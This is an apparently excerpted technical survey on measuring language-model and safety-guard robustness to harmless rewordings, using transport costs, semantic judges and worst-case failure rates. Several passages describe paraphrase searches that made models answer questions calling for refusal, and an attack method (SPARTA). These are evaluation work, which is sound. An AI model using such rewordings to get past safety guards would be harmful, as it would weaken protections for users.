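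Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it raised scores so much that some guards no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by 0.7 points for the larger guards and 1.3 for the smaller ones. A guard that rates every reply safe has a flip rate of zero, just as a text classifier that always gives the same answer has large certified radii.

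With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate over the six guards fell from 36% to 15%, and accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.9%. The smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training, 6.5%, but it labelled only 49% of the benchmark correctly. The training uses no true labels, so it cannot correct a guard that mislabels every version of a reply.

The gains carried over only partly to Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, which the training had not covered. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell for all six guards, but flips among confidently safe replies rose for three of them, including from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B.

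### Typing errors, tone and layout

Language models that answer users directly also fail on harmless changes. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 208 patient messages without changing the medical facts and gave them to four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. They checked whether the models changed their advice about managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or referral. They subtracted the changes that appeared when they reran the original message, because the models choose words partly at random.

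The table shows the extra changes in advice about managing at home. The edit counts are rough estimates for a 1,000-character message, based on the procedures and the average growth in length.

| Change to the message | Character edits | Extra changes in advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks for full stops | about 10 | 6.8 points |
| Lower case throughout | about 25 | 6.0 |
| Letters inserted or replaced at 3% of positions | about 30 | 7.0 |
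| Spaces or line breaks inserted at 1.5% of positions | about 30 | 6.4 |
| Hedging words ("maybe", "I think") | at least 40 | 9.8 |
| Dramatic words ("wow", "really") | at least 100 | 12.9 |
| Capitals throughout | about 750 | 5.4 |

Switching to capitals takes about 75 times as many edits as adding exclamation marks and had a slightly smaller effect. Under the Levenshtein distance, a small radius would therefore include the failures from exclamation marks but miss those from capitals. The judged cost is zero for all seven changes if the judge accepts that they keep the same meaning.

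The effects on the other two questions were smaller, and extra spaces had no significant effect on tests and referrals. When the advice changed, it often became less safe. On average, the alterations raised the share of cases in which a model wrongly told a patient to manage at home by about 4 percentage points. In a separate test of diagnosis on 1,333 cases, typing errors and extra spaces lowered the models' accuracy by about 7% to 9%.

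A judge might hesitate over the dramatic messages, since a frightened tone could be medically relevant. One check is whether people also change their decisions. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students answer the same three questions. When the patient's gender or tone changed, the models changed their choices more than the students did. The students changed theirs more when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary. They then recommended fewer resources and more care at home, which suggests that the new format had hidden or played down some facts. The test is noisy, because the students agreed with each other only moderately even on unaltered cases.

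Layout can have much larger effects. Benchmarks often put a few solved examples before the question. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 characters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy varied by 16 to 29 points in four open models. GPT-4o got 78.6% right with "@" and 33.0% with "?". If a judge accepts all 30 separators, GPT-4o's worst-case failure rate on this test is at least 67%, and it may be higher because the worst separator can differ between questions. Replacing each separator takes one character edit. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator to expect raised its average accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9%.

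The tokenizer may be part of the reason that changes which keep a prompt's meaning can alter a model's failure rate. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks, adding meaningless characters such as line breaks to the end of the prompt. The share of tasks solved ranged from 0% to 34% across nine endings. Such characters can change how the tokenizer splits the text at the point where the model has to continue it.

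Newer models are less sensitive to prompt wording on some tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Claude Opus 4 got between 97.8% and 98.0% right under three styles of prompt, and GPT-5's accuracy also stayed within two points. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on one legal classification task, where about half the right answers were "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with a prompt containing examples and 45.5% with a simpler one. Removing the examples changes more than the layout, so a strict judge might not accept the two prompts as equivalent.

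Stable averages also don't rule out failures on single questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, with randomness switched off. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, yet some models gave conflicting answers to different wordings of the same question for up to 47% of questions. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as written and 89.7% on average over all wordings. The share of problems with at least one failing wording must be at least the average failure rate over wordings, so GPT-4.1's worst-case failure rate is at least 10.3%, compared with 6.0% on the original wording.

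### Finite lists

No one can test every acceptable rewording of a prompt. If the judge makes no mistakes, the worst-case failure rate measured on a finite list is a lower bound on the true rate, and it depends on the length of the list. If a model fails on 2% of the acceptable rewordings of a prompt, ten random rewordings would all pass 82% of the time, and a hundred would all pass 13% of the time. Comparing two models therefore requires the same number of rewordings for both, and preferably the same texts.

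The kind of rewording matters even more than the number of rewordings. Before the consistency training, Granite Guardian 2B changed its verdict on 0.77% of the replies it had confidently judged safe when the rewordings were ordinary, and on 49.44% when they were in the four unusual styles. Some lists exclude whole kinds of change. For example, Faghih and colleagues kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, which removes most changes of layout and punctuation.

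The judged cost is zero for both a missing comma and a rewording in pirate talk, whereas a tester using a radius could count the pirate talk as farther away. If the worst case is taken over every text that a judge would accept, including very long and strange ones, the failure rate is probably close to 100% for many tasks. The choice of list therefore has to limit the worst case, as the radius does under other costs.

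### Judges make mistakes

A judge that accepts rewordings that change the meaning adds false failures, which can push the reported failure rate above the true one. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted pairs rated 4 or more as equivalent. Of the pairs the judge accepted, 64% were equivalent, and it found 57% of all equivalent pairs. The share of accepted pairs that were equivalent reached 92% only when they kept judgements made with at least 98% confidence, and the judge then found 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

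These figures may be too pessimistic for rewordings. Only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most of a model's attempted paraphrases probably are. The judge wrongly accepted about 10% of the non-equivalent pairs. If nine out of ten candidate rewordings are genuine and the error rates stay the same, only about 2% of the accepted ones are wrong. But a slight change in meaning is harder to spot than a pair of unrelated sentences. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" is paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase lets authorized people in, so part of that rise may be justified.

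Faghih and colleagues used stricter checks. They kept a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information as the original and a second model judged that each text follows from the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Even a small error rate in judging rewordings matters, because one wrongly accepted rewording is enough to make a prompt count as a failure. If 2% of accepted rewordings change the meaning and each prompt has ten accepted rewordings, about 18% of prompts have at least one that changes the meaning. A longer list brings the search closer to the true worst case but makes this problem worse. The best remedy is to have people check the rewordings on which the model fails, which are far fewer than the whole list.

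A rewording can keep a prompt's meaning but change its correct answer, as almost any rewording of "How many words does this question contain?" does. The judge should therefore decide whether the same response is still right, rather than whether the meaning is the same.

### Chains of rewordings

In theory, if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Judgements of sameness are not transitive in this way, because each can overlook a small difference and the differences add up. For example, someone could reword "Is it safe to drink wine while taking ibuprofen?" by replacing "safe" with "all right", then "acceptable", then "permitted", and finally "legal". A lenient judge might accept each step, but the last question is about the law and has a different answer from the first.

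A judge may accept every step in a chain of rewordings from "safe" to "legal" but reject the pair itself. This does not affect the worst-case failure rate as long as the judge compares each rewording directly with the original prompt, because a transport plan moves each prompt only once and the rejected move from "safe" to "legal" has infinite cost. If the tester requires the cost to obey the triangle inequality, however, the cost from "safe" to "legal" can be no more than the sum of the steps, which is zero. The derivation of the worst-case rate does not use that inequality, so there is no reason to impose it.

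Grouping software can also create chains. *VISTA* (2026) links every two answers that a model judges equivalent and puts all connected answers into one group, so two answers can share a group even if the judge rejected them as a pair. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes a procedure that compares each new answer with the first member of each group, which prevents long chains but makes the groups depend on the order of comparison. Its appendix notes that the judgements are not strictly transitive but reports no noticeable problem in practice. That result comes from grouping a model's short answers and may not carry over to a worst-case search, which specifically targets the rare chains that go wrong.

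*Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) proposes giving a model all three pairs from three texts and checking that, whenever it accepts two pairs as rewordings, it also accepts the third. A tester can use this check to measure how often the model accepts two pairs but rejects the third.

Rewriting a text that is already a rewrite creates chains too. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated texts into another language and back, and small changes in wording and fact accumulated. Stricter instructions and less randomness reduced the drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, most models kept successive paraphrases about equally similar to the original after a first drop. However, a similarity score can miss a reversed meaning, and an average over texts gives little information about the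 worst chain. If each step keeps the meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps in a chain keep it only about 60% of the time.

*A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) limits chains of paraphrases to a fixed number of intermediate texts. When estimating a failure rate, it is safer for the judge to compare every rewording directly with the tested prompt, however many rewrites produced it.

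## A combined cost used to compare language models

A judged cost is zero for every rewording the judge accepts, whatever the size of the change. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, 2024) keep the judge but assign different costs to the rewordings it accepts. They also let the worst case change how common each prompt is, and they use the result to rank language models.

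### The cost and the inverted question

Their cost has three parts:

1. GPT-4 reads the original and the altered text and decides whether they ask the same question. If it decides that they don't, the cost is infinite.
2. If it accepts the pair, the cost $d(x,y)$ combines the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, computed by an OpenAI encoder, with the ratio of their token counts (the longer divided by the shorter).
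3. A separate charge applies when a prompt becomes more or less common.

Unless GPT-4 misjudges a pair, the first rule excludes edits that change the meaning. Of cosine distance's two errors, only one can then remain, which is assigning a high cost to full restatements.

The third part needs a weight $w$ for every prompt. All weights start at 1, and they must still average 1 after the shift. A weight of 3 means that the prompt has become three times as common. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, proposed adding the two charges together:

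$$\theta_1\,w\,d(x,y)+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1).$$

The second term is zero at $w=1$ and positive everywhere else. Its average over all prompts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new frequencies and the old ones. The constants $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ scale the penalties for rewording and reweighting. Because $1/\theta_1+1/\theta_2$ is fixed, lowering one constant raises the other. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only the frequencies can change. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, only the texts can change, and the cost is an ordinary transport cost.

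Liu and colleagues also fix an error rate $\varepsilon$, such as 50%, and ask for the least average cost $S(\varepsilon)$ of any shift that makes the model fail that often. A higher value means a more stable model. When only the texts can change, $S(\varepsilon)$ is the radius at which the worst-case failure rate first reaches $\varepsilon$. The tester has to choose an error rate instead of a radius.

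### The dual formula

Finding $S(\varepsilon)$ looks like a search over all distributions and all weights, but it reduces to a search over one number $h$:

$$S(\varepsilon)=\max_{h\ge0}\Big\{h\varepsilon-\theta_2\log E\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\max(0,\,h-\theta_1 d(X))}{\theta_2}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $d(x)$ is the distance to failure, as before. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove the formula for general prediction models in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*. The formula takes this form when every answer is either right or wrong.

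One half of the proof gives a lower bound on the cost of a shift. Suppose each unit of failing probability earns a reward of $h$. Moving prompt $x$ to its nearest failing text is worthwhile if $h$ exceeds $\theta_1 d(x)$, so the gain per unit of weight is $g(x)=\max(0,h-\theta_1 d(x))$. A shift can also raise the weights of prompts with large gains. The net gain after the cost of reweighting is largest when the weights are proportional to $\exp(g(x)/\theta_2)$, and this maximum is $\theta_2\log E[\exp(g(X)/\theta_2)]$. Any shift that reaches the error rate $\varepsilon$ earns at least $h\varepsilon$ in rewards, so it must cost at least $h\varepsilon$ minus the maximum net gain.

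Of the 100 prompts in the first section's example, 2 fail as written, 3 are at distance 1, 5 at distance 2, 10 at distance 4 and 80 at distance 10. With $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$ and a target of 10%, the best $h$ is about 2.45. Moving a prompt from distance 1 has a cost of 2, which is less than the reward $h$, but moving one from distance 2 has a cost of 4, which is more. The lowest-cost shift therefore moves the three prompts at distance 1 and makes them 1.2 times as common, and it makes the two prompts that already fail 3.2 times as common. These five prompts then make up 10% of the total, and $S$ is 0.137.

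A second model fails on 4 of its 100 prompts, and the other 96 are at distance 3. The table gives $S(10\%)$ for both models.

| Permitted shifts | First model (2 failures, others nearby) | Second model (4 failures, others farther away) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording only ($\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=\infty$) | 0.130 | 0.180 |
| Both ($\theta_1=\theta_2=2$) | 0.137 | 0.067 |
| Reweighting only ($\theta_1=\infty$, $\theta_2=1$) | 0.084 | 0.034 |

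The second model is more stable against rewording but less stable against reweighting, because reweighting makes existing failures more common and the second model has twice as many of them. The ranking depends on the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and both rankings are valid.

The same thing happens with trained models. *Stability Analysis via Distribution Perturbation* (Li, 2024), a talk on the general framework, describes networks that predict people's incomes from tables of personal data. A network trained against small changes in its inputs was unstable when the mix of people changed, while another, trained to concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, was unstable when the inputs changed.

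The framework can also isolate one kind of change by giving all others infinite cost. On the income data, Li found that an ordinary network was most sensitive to the entry recording a person's race as American Indian. Training against changes in that entry alone raised accuracy on the racial group with the worst results. Someone testing a language model could similarly allow only typing errors, then only changes of tone, and get a separate figure for each.

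### An error in the printed formula

The cost that Liu and colleagues print for rewording is

$$d(x,y)=\cos(x,y)\cdot\max\Big(\frac{n_x}{n_y},\frac{n_y}{n_x}\Big),$$

where $\cos(x,y)$ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings and $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the token counts. This uses similarity where it should use distance. An unchanged prompt has similarity 1 and ratio 1, so leaving it alone costs 1. A rewording of the same length with similarity 0.6 costs only 0.6. Among rewordings of equal length, the least similar is the cheapest, and only the GPT-4 check keeps unrelated texts from being cheaper still.

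The duality theorem in the 2023 paper assumes that an unchanged point has zero cost, and the printed formula violates this assumption. The general framework satisfies it because Blanchet and colleagues measure changes in the input by squared straight-line distance, which is zero when nothing changes.

The printed formula also contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that an infinite $\theta_1$ leaves only reweighting. With an infinite $\theta_1$, an unchanged prompt would have infinite cost under this formula, so every shift would too, including no shift at all. They describe the quantity as a distance and write that it penalizes changes in meaning, so they very probably intended a distance. But the similarity also appears in their dual formula and their proof, and it is unclear which version produced the reported results.

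Replacing the similarity with one minus the similarity would fix this but create another problem. The token ratio multiplies the distance, so if two texts have the same embedding, the product is zero whatever their lengths. For example, if the encoder cuts off its input after 512 tokens, appending 5,400 tokens of filler to a 600-token prompt would make it ten times as long at zero transport cost.

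A sum avoids this. The token ratio minus the cosine similarity equals the cosine distance plus the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. It is zero for an unchanged prompt, and it still reflects a difference in length when the embeddings coincide. The table compares the three versions on invented rewordings.

| Change | Similarity | Token ratio | As printed | Distance × ratio | Ratio − similarity |
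|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typing error | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Close restatement, longer | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Loose restatement, longer | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Filler that the encoder ignores | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Length dominates the sum for short prompts, because one extra token in a ten-token question adds 0.1, which is more than the cosine distance of many one-word changes. To correct this, a tester would have to multiply the length term by a constant, perhaps chosen by asking people which of two rewordings is the bigger change.

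### A finite list of rewordings

Evaluating $d(x)$ exactly would require searching every text. Liu and colleagues restrict the worst case to a finite list of natural-sounding rewordings of each question, which reduces the dual formula to an easy problem with one unknown. To build the lists, a helper model (Vicuna-13B) repeatedly reworded each question while GPT-4 checked whether the tested model's answers were wrong.

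Because the lists are finite, $S$ is only an upper bound on the value for all acceptable rewordings. The gap may be large because the search was for rewordings that cause failure, not for the lowest-cost ones among them. Each list must also include the original question. The printed formula takes its maximum over the generated rewordings alone, which would force every prompt to be reworded even when no change is needed.

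Using Vicuna-13B as the helper may affect the comparison because it was also one of the tested models. Its rewordings might work unusually well or badly on itself.

### How the rankings changed

Liu and colleagues tested eight open models: Vicuna-7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Qwen2-7B. All are far weaker than current models, so the results are useful for evaluating the method but not for judging current models.

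The first of two tasks used 330 questions that a model should refuse to answer, 30 in each of 11 areas such as fraud and malware. Liu and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of this task because the search rarely succeeded against them. The second task used 1,000 ordinary questions and instructions from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 marked each reply as right or wrong.

On the questions that call for refusal, the search found a failing rewording for 84.2% of questions with Vicuna-13B and 86.4% with ChatGLM2. Vicuna-13B is slightly more robust by this measure but less stable by $S$, which was lower for Vicuna-13B with $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$ and error thresholds between 10% and 20%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the failing rewordings, meaning their length and their similarity to the original, matters as well as the search's success rate.

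The success rate counts every prompt that has a failing rewording on its list, whatever the rewording's cost, while at a low threshold $S$ depends mostly on the lowest-cost failing rewordings. Suppose one model has failing rewordings for 84 of 100 prompts, 20 of them at cost 0.05 and 64 at cost 0.4, and a second model has them for 86 prompts, all at cost 0.2. With rewording only and $\theta_1=1$, the cost of reaching a 10% error rate is 0.005 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. The cost of reaching 50% is 0.13 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The order switches at a threshold of 35%.

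Two problems weaken the reported reversal. First, the success rates are almost tied. If they are shares of the 330 questions, they correspond to 278 and 285 questions, a difference that chance could easily produce, so neither model is clearly better by this measure. Second, the printed formula uses a similarity, but the experiments may have used a distance. If they used a distance, Vicuna-13B's low value suggests that small changes were enough to make it fail. If they used the similarity as printed, the low value could equally come from rewordings that were short but very unlike the originals, which would support nearly the opposite conclusion about the quality of the rewordings.

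The rankings also changed with the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. When Liu and colleagues varied them at a fixed error rate of 50%, the models' curves crossed in many places on the refusal task and on Alpaca, as one would expect from the two invented models above. A single ranking by $S$ therefore depends on a choice of weights that the data do not determine. A tester who knows that users will mostly reword the same questions should assign a low cost to rewording, and one who expects a different mix of questions should assign a low cost to reweighting.

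Mistral-7B was very stable on Alpaca compared with the other 7-billion-parameter models but much less stable on the refusal task. Liu and colleagues suggest that understanding subtle wording makes a model easier to manipulate through role-play. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that Mistral-7B had less training in refusing.

### Reusing labels from an older model

An embedding cost can also help estimate a new model's average performance rather than its worst-case performance. When people have rated an older model's responses but not yet the new model's, *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses transport to decide which of the old ratings are most relevant to the new model.

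Their method starts from a cheap prediction. A group of small language models judges every response, old and new. The judges make mistakes, and the old responses, which people have rated, show how large those mistakes are. Write $g_i$ for the human rating of old response $i$ and $\hat g_i$ for the judges' rating. The estimate for the new model is

$$\text{average judges' rating of the new responses}\;+\;\sum_i w_i\,(g_i-\hat g_i),$$

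with weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. OTROPE chooses the weights that bring the old responses as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance. The cost is the distance between the embeddings of the prompt and response together.

Since the weights are otherwise free, the solution is simple. Each new response sends its probability to the nearest old response, and the weight of an old response is the share of new responses that are nearest to it. Suppose there are three rated responses, and the judges wrongly recorded a win for one of them, a response that people had rated a loss. Of ten new responses, all of which the judges count as wins, only one is nearest to that response. The estimated win rate is then 1 − 0.1 = 90%. Equal weights would have given 67%. (In practice the program adds a smoothing term to the transport problem, which spreads the weights out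 somewhat.)

Apart from the smoothing, the weights depend only on the order of the distances. Squaring every distance leaves them unchanged but would change $S$ and any worst-case failure rate at a fixed radius.

The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on responses with nearby embeddings. If their error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound limits the bias in the correction to $L$ times the Wasserstein distance that remains after reweighting. The assumption is doubtful when changing one word reverses a response's meaning, because the two versions have nearby embeddings but the judges may be right about one and wrong about the other.

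Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The rated responses came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and the new models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They estimated the share of comparisons that each new model won against four weaker models, which was 75.5% for GPT-4 and 60.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With five small judges deciding by majority vote, the average error over ten runs was 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.3 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When all old ratings had equal weight, the errors were 12.4 and 10.8 points. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, used as the only judge without any correction, was off by 15.3 and 22.8 points.

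### How much the embedding mattered

Xiang and colleagues also changed the cost and repeated the test. One variant replaced the encoder bge-m3 with TF-IDF, which only counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. Another kept bge-m3 but compressed its vectors to 64 numbers instead of 128. A third added up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of using straight-line distance. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for judges who decide by majority vote.

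| Cost | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| bge-m3, 128 numbers, straight-line distance | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| bge-m3, 64 numbers, straight-line distance | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| bge-m3, 128 numbers, absolute differences | not tested | 3.4 |
| TF-IDF | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| Equal weights, no transport | 12.4 | 10.8 |

They describe the method as reasonably robust to the choice of representation, because it usually still had the lowest error of the methods compared. The size of the error was much less stable, ranging from 0.7 to 10.6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In two of the seven tests, transport improved on equal weights by one point or less. Word counts did better than the trained encoder for one model and about four times worse for the other, so these results do not show that either is the better cost.

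TF-IDF looks better in a second set of results, where a small network combined the judges' votes. The errors were 1.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, both lower than with bge-m3. But the network takes the embedding as its input, so changing the encoder changes the judges' combined ratings as well as the transport cost. The error of the equal-weights estimate, which uses no transport, also fell for GPT-4, from 8.6 points to 2.8. The majority-vote results are therefore a cleaner comparison of the transport costs.

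Reweighting cannot help much if no old response resembles the new ones. Xiang and colleagues measured the resemblance by dividing each new response's distance to the nearest old response by its distance to the nearest other new response. On Chatbot Arena the ratio was about 0.98, so the old responses covered the new ones well. On RewardBench 2, where the new responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or from a mixture of that model and human writers, the ratio was between 5.7 and 5.9. The errors there were larger, between 6.6 and 10.3 points, but still lower than those of the other methods. A tester could run the same check before using an embedding cost to set a radius from a second collection of prompts.

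## One set of failures measured under four costs

All numbers in this example are invented. For each of 1,000 prompts, a tester knows the nearest text on which the model fails. The table gives the distance to that text under four costs: Levenshtein distance in characters, cosine distance, the 0–1 cost and the judged cost.

| Prompts | Nearest failing text | Edits | Cosine distance | 0–1 cost | Judged cost |
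|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The prompt as written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | The prompt with a typing error | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 | A paraphrase | 40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 | A different request | 60 | 0.50 | 1 | infinite |

In this example, the same failing text is nearest under all four costs, which keeps the arithmetic simple. With a real model, the nearest failing text could depend on the cost.

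If the tester allows an average of 0.5 edits per prompt, the total is 500 edits. In the worst case, the closest prompts move first, so the typing errors use 90 edits. The other 410 cover 10.25 paraphrases, which gives a worst-case rate of 11.0%. Under the cosine cost, a radius of 0.02 gives a total of 20. The typing errors use 4.5 and the rest covers 155 paraphrases, so the rate is 25.5%. Under the 0–1 cost, a radius of 0.02 adds two percentage points to the measured 1%, giving 3%. Under the judged cost, typing errors and paraphrases have zero cost and moving to a different request is not allowed, so the rate is 40% at any radius.

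### Radii that pay for the same change

The radii 0.5 and 0.02 were arbitrary and in different units. One remedy is to pick a reference change and set each radius to the cost of making that change in a fixed share of prompts. Paraphrasing 10% of the prompts has an average transport cost of 4 edits, 0.010 in cosine distance, or 0.1 under the 0–1 cost. The table also gives the rates when the reference change is a typing error in 10% of the prompts.

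| Cost | Arbitrary radius | Radius for paraphrasing 10% | Radius for typing errors in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 11.0% | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| Cosine distance | 25.5% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| 0–1 | 3.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Judged | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

With the paraphrase as the reference, edit distance gives a higher rate than cosine distance, whereas before it gave less than half as much. The reason is that a typing error costs a fortieth of a paraphrase in edits but half of one in cosine distance. Each radius pays for 100 paraphrases. Moving the 90 prompts that fail after a typing error uses up the equivalent of 2.25 paraphrases under edit distance, 45 under cosine distance and 90 under the 0–1 cost. If $\rho$ is the cost of a typing error divided by the cost of a paraphrase, and $\rho$ is at most 1, the worst-case rate is

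$$1\%+9\%+(10\%-9\%\cdot\rho)=20\%-9\%\cdot\rho.$$

Using a reference change removes the arbitrary scale of a cost, since doubling every distance leaves $\rho$ unchanged. The remaining differences between costs come from how large each one makes a typing error compared with a paraphrase.

The choice of reference still matters. With typing errors as the reference, the failure rate under cosine distance is again slightly above the rate under edit distance, and all three rates are close together because the budget covers little besides the typing errors. A tester who tried both references could report whichever order looked better, so it is best to choose the reference before running the model. The method also assumes the tester can guess what share of users will make the change, and the 10% here is a guess.

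### Adding reversals with the old answers

So far the tester has graded each altered prompt against its own correct answer. Now suppose the tester grades against the original prompt's answer instead, and a one-word edit reverses the meaning of each of the 600 prompts in the last row. The transport cost of each edit is 10 characters or 0.04 in cosine distance. The model answers the reversed prompts correctly, but the tester counts each answer as a failure.

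These distances are not unusually small. In Kersting and colleagues' sentence about grants, adding "not" takes four character edits while adding "very well" takes ten, and "not" moves the embedding half as far. Frias attributes the pattern to how people write, since they usually negate a sentence by modifying it instead of replacing it.

At the arbitrary radii, the rate under edit distance rises from 11.0% to 14.1%, because the 410 edits left after the typing errors are now enough for 41 reversals. The rate under cosine distance rises from 25.5% to 51.0%, because a reversal has become the lowest-cost change and the whole budget goes to 500 reversals. All 500 are false failures, and the worst case no longer includes any of the typing errors or paraphrases that actually make the model fail.

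At radii that allow paraphrasing 10% of the prompts, the worst-case failure rate is 49.1% under edit distance and 26.0% under cosine distance. Reversals do not affect the 0–1 rates, which depend only on the measured rate and the radius. The judged rate stays at 40% if the judge rejects all 600 reversals, but would be 43% if the judge accepted 5% of them by mistake.

### Comparisons on real data

No published study seems to have computed one language model's worst-case failure rate under several transport costs. The closest comparison is in finance, where *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Yadav and Mehra, 2026) analyses a single portfolio model under two ground metrics. In the model, an investor divides money among assets, and the worst case shifts the assets' returns.

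If the cost of a shift is the largest change in any one return, the worst shift within a radius of $r$ lowers every return by $r$, so every portfolio loses an extra $r$ on average. If the cost is instead the sum of the changes, the worst shift puts the whole change on the largest holding. A portfolio in one asset still loses an extra $r$ on average, but one divided equally among ten assets loses only an extra $r/10$.

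Yadav and Mehra prove that, at large radii, the investor concentrates on few assets under the largest-change cost and diversifies under the sum. Their tests on 90 companies from the FTSE index over 3,341 trading days confirmed that the model degenerates under the largest-change cost. The 0–1 cost on text has a similar defect, because it adds the same amount to every model's failure rate.

For text, *Prototype Transformer* (2026) measures the same harmless changes in both units. The paper proposes a new language-model architecture and tests it on 3,500 pairs of short sentences. The table gives the paper's average similarities, computed with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as cosine distances.

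| Change | Character edits | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 1.03 | 0.225 |
| Synonym | 5.89 | 0.172 |
| Different word form | 1.00 | 0.119 |
| Abbreviation | 7.23 | 0.106 |
| Contraction | 2.54 | 0.105 |
| British or American spelling | 1.20 | 0.044 |
| Punctuation | 1.09 | 0.017 |

A typing error takes about a sixth as many edits as a synonym swap but moves the embedding farther, so edit distance and cosine distance rank the two changes in opposite orders. If the 300 prompts in the example failed after a synonym swap instead of a paraphrase, and the radius were just large enough to allow a synonym swap in 10% of the prompts, these averages would give a worst-case rate of 18.4% under edit distance and 11.0% under cosine distance. The worst case under cosine distance would include no typing errors.

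The sentences in this test are very short, such as "He was happy", so a misspelled word makes up a large part of the text. Typing errors in long prompts probably move the embedding much less.

### Radii from human judgement

A tester cannot get a radius for future shifts from the tested prompts alone. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) makes this point about simulator data, explaining that limiting real-world risk requires some information about how far the simulator differs from the real world. Human judgement is one source of such information.

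A tester can set a limit using people's ratings of how similar two texts are, then look up the corresponding cosine distance. That distance depends heavily on the encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine similarity near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

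Tacheny corrects this by fitting a function for each encoder that converts cosine similarity into the human rating. The simplest function is the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, where $s$ is the similarity and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the 5,749 rated pairs. At a limit of 0.8, people agreed with 29.0% to 73.4% of the acceptances before the correction, depending on the encoder, and with 78.9% to 85.9% afterwards.

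The correction cannot repair a bad transport cost, because its functions always increase, so a reversal that is closer to the prompt than a paraphrase stays closer. An increasing function can still change the worst-case rate. Squaring every cosine distance, for example, keeps all pairs in the same order, so any limit per text can be squared too and will allow the same texts. But in the illustrative example, squaring reduces the transport cost of a typing error from half that of a paraphrase to a quarter. With the radius again set to paraphrase 10% of the prompts, the worst-case rate rises from 15.5% to 17.75%.

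Limits set from human ratings also depend on the raters and their instructions. On two datasets with different rating instructions, Tacheny's corrected scores no longer matched the human ratings, although the encoders still agreed with one another. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models with paraphrases, used annotated pairs to set a minimum similarity of 0.825 for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Precision at that limit was 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases.

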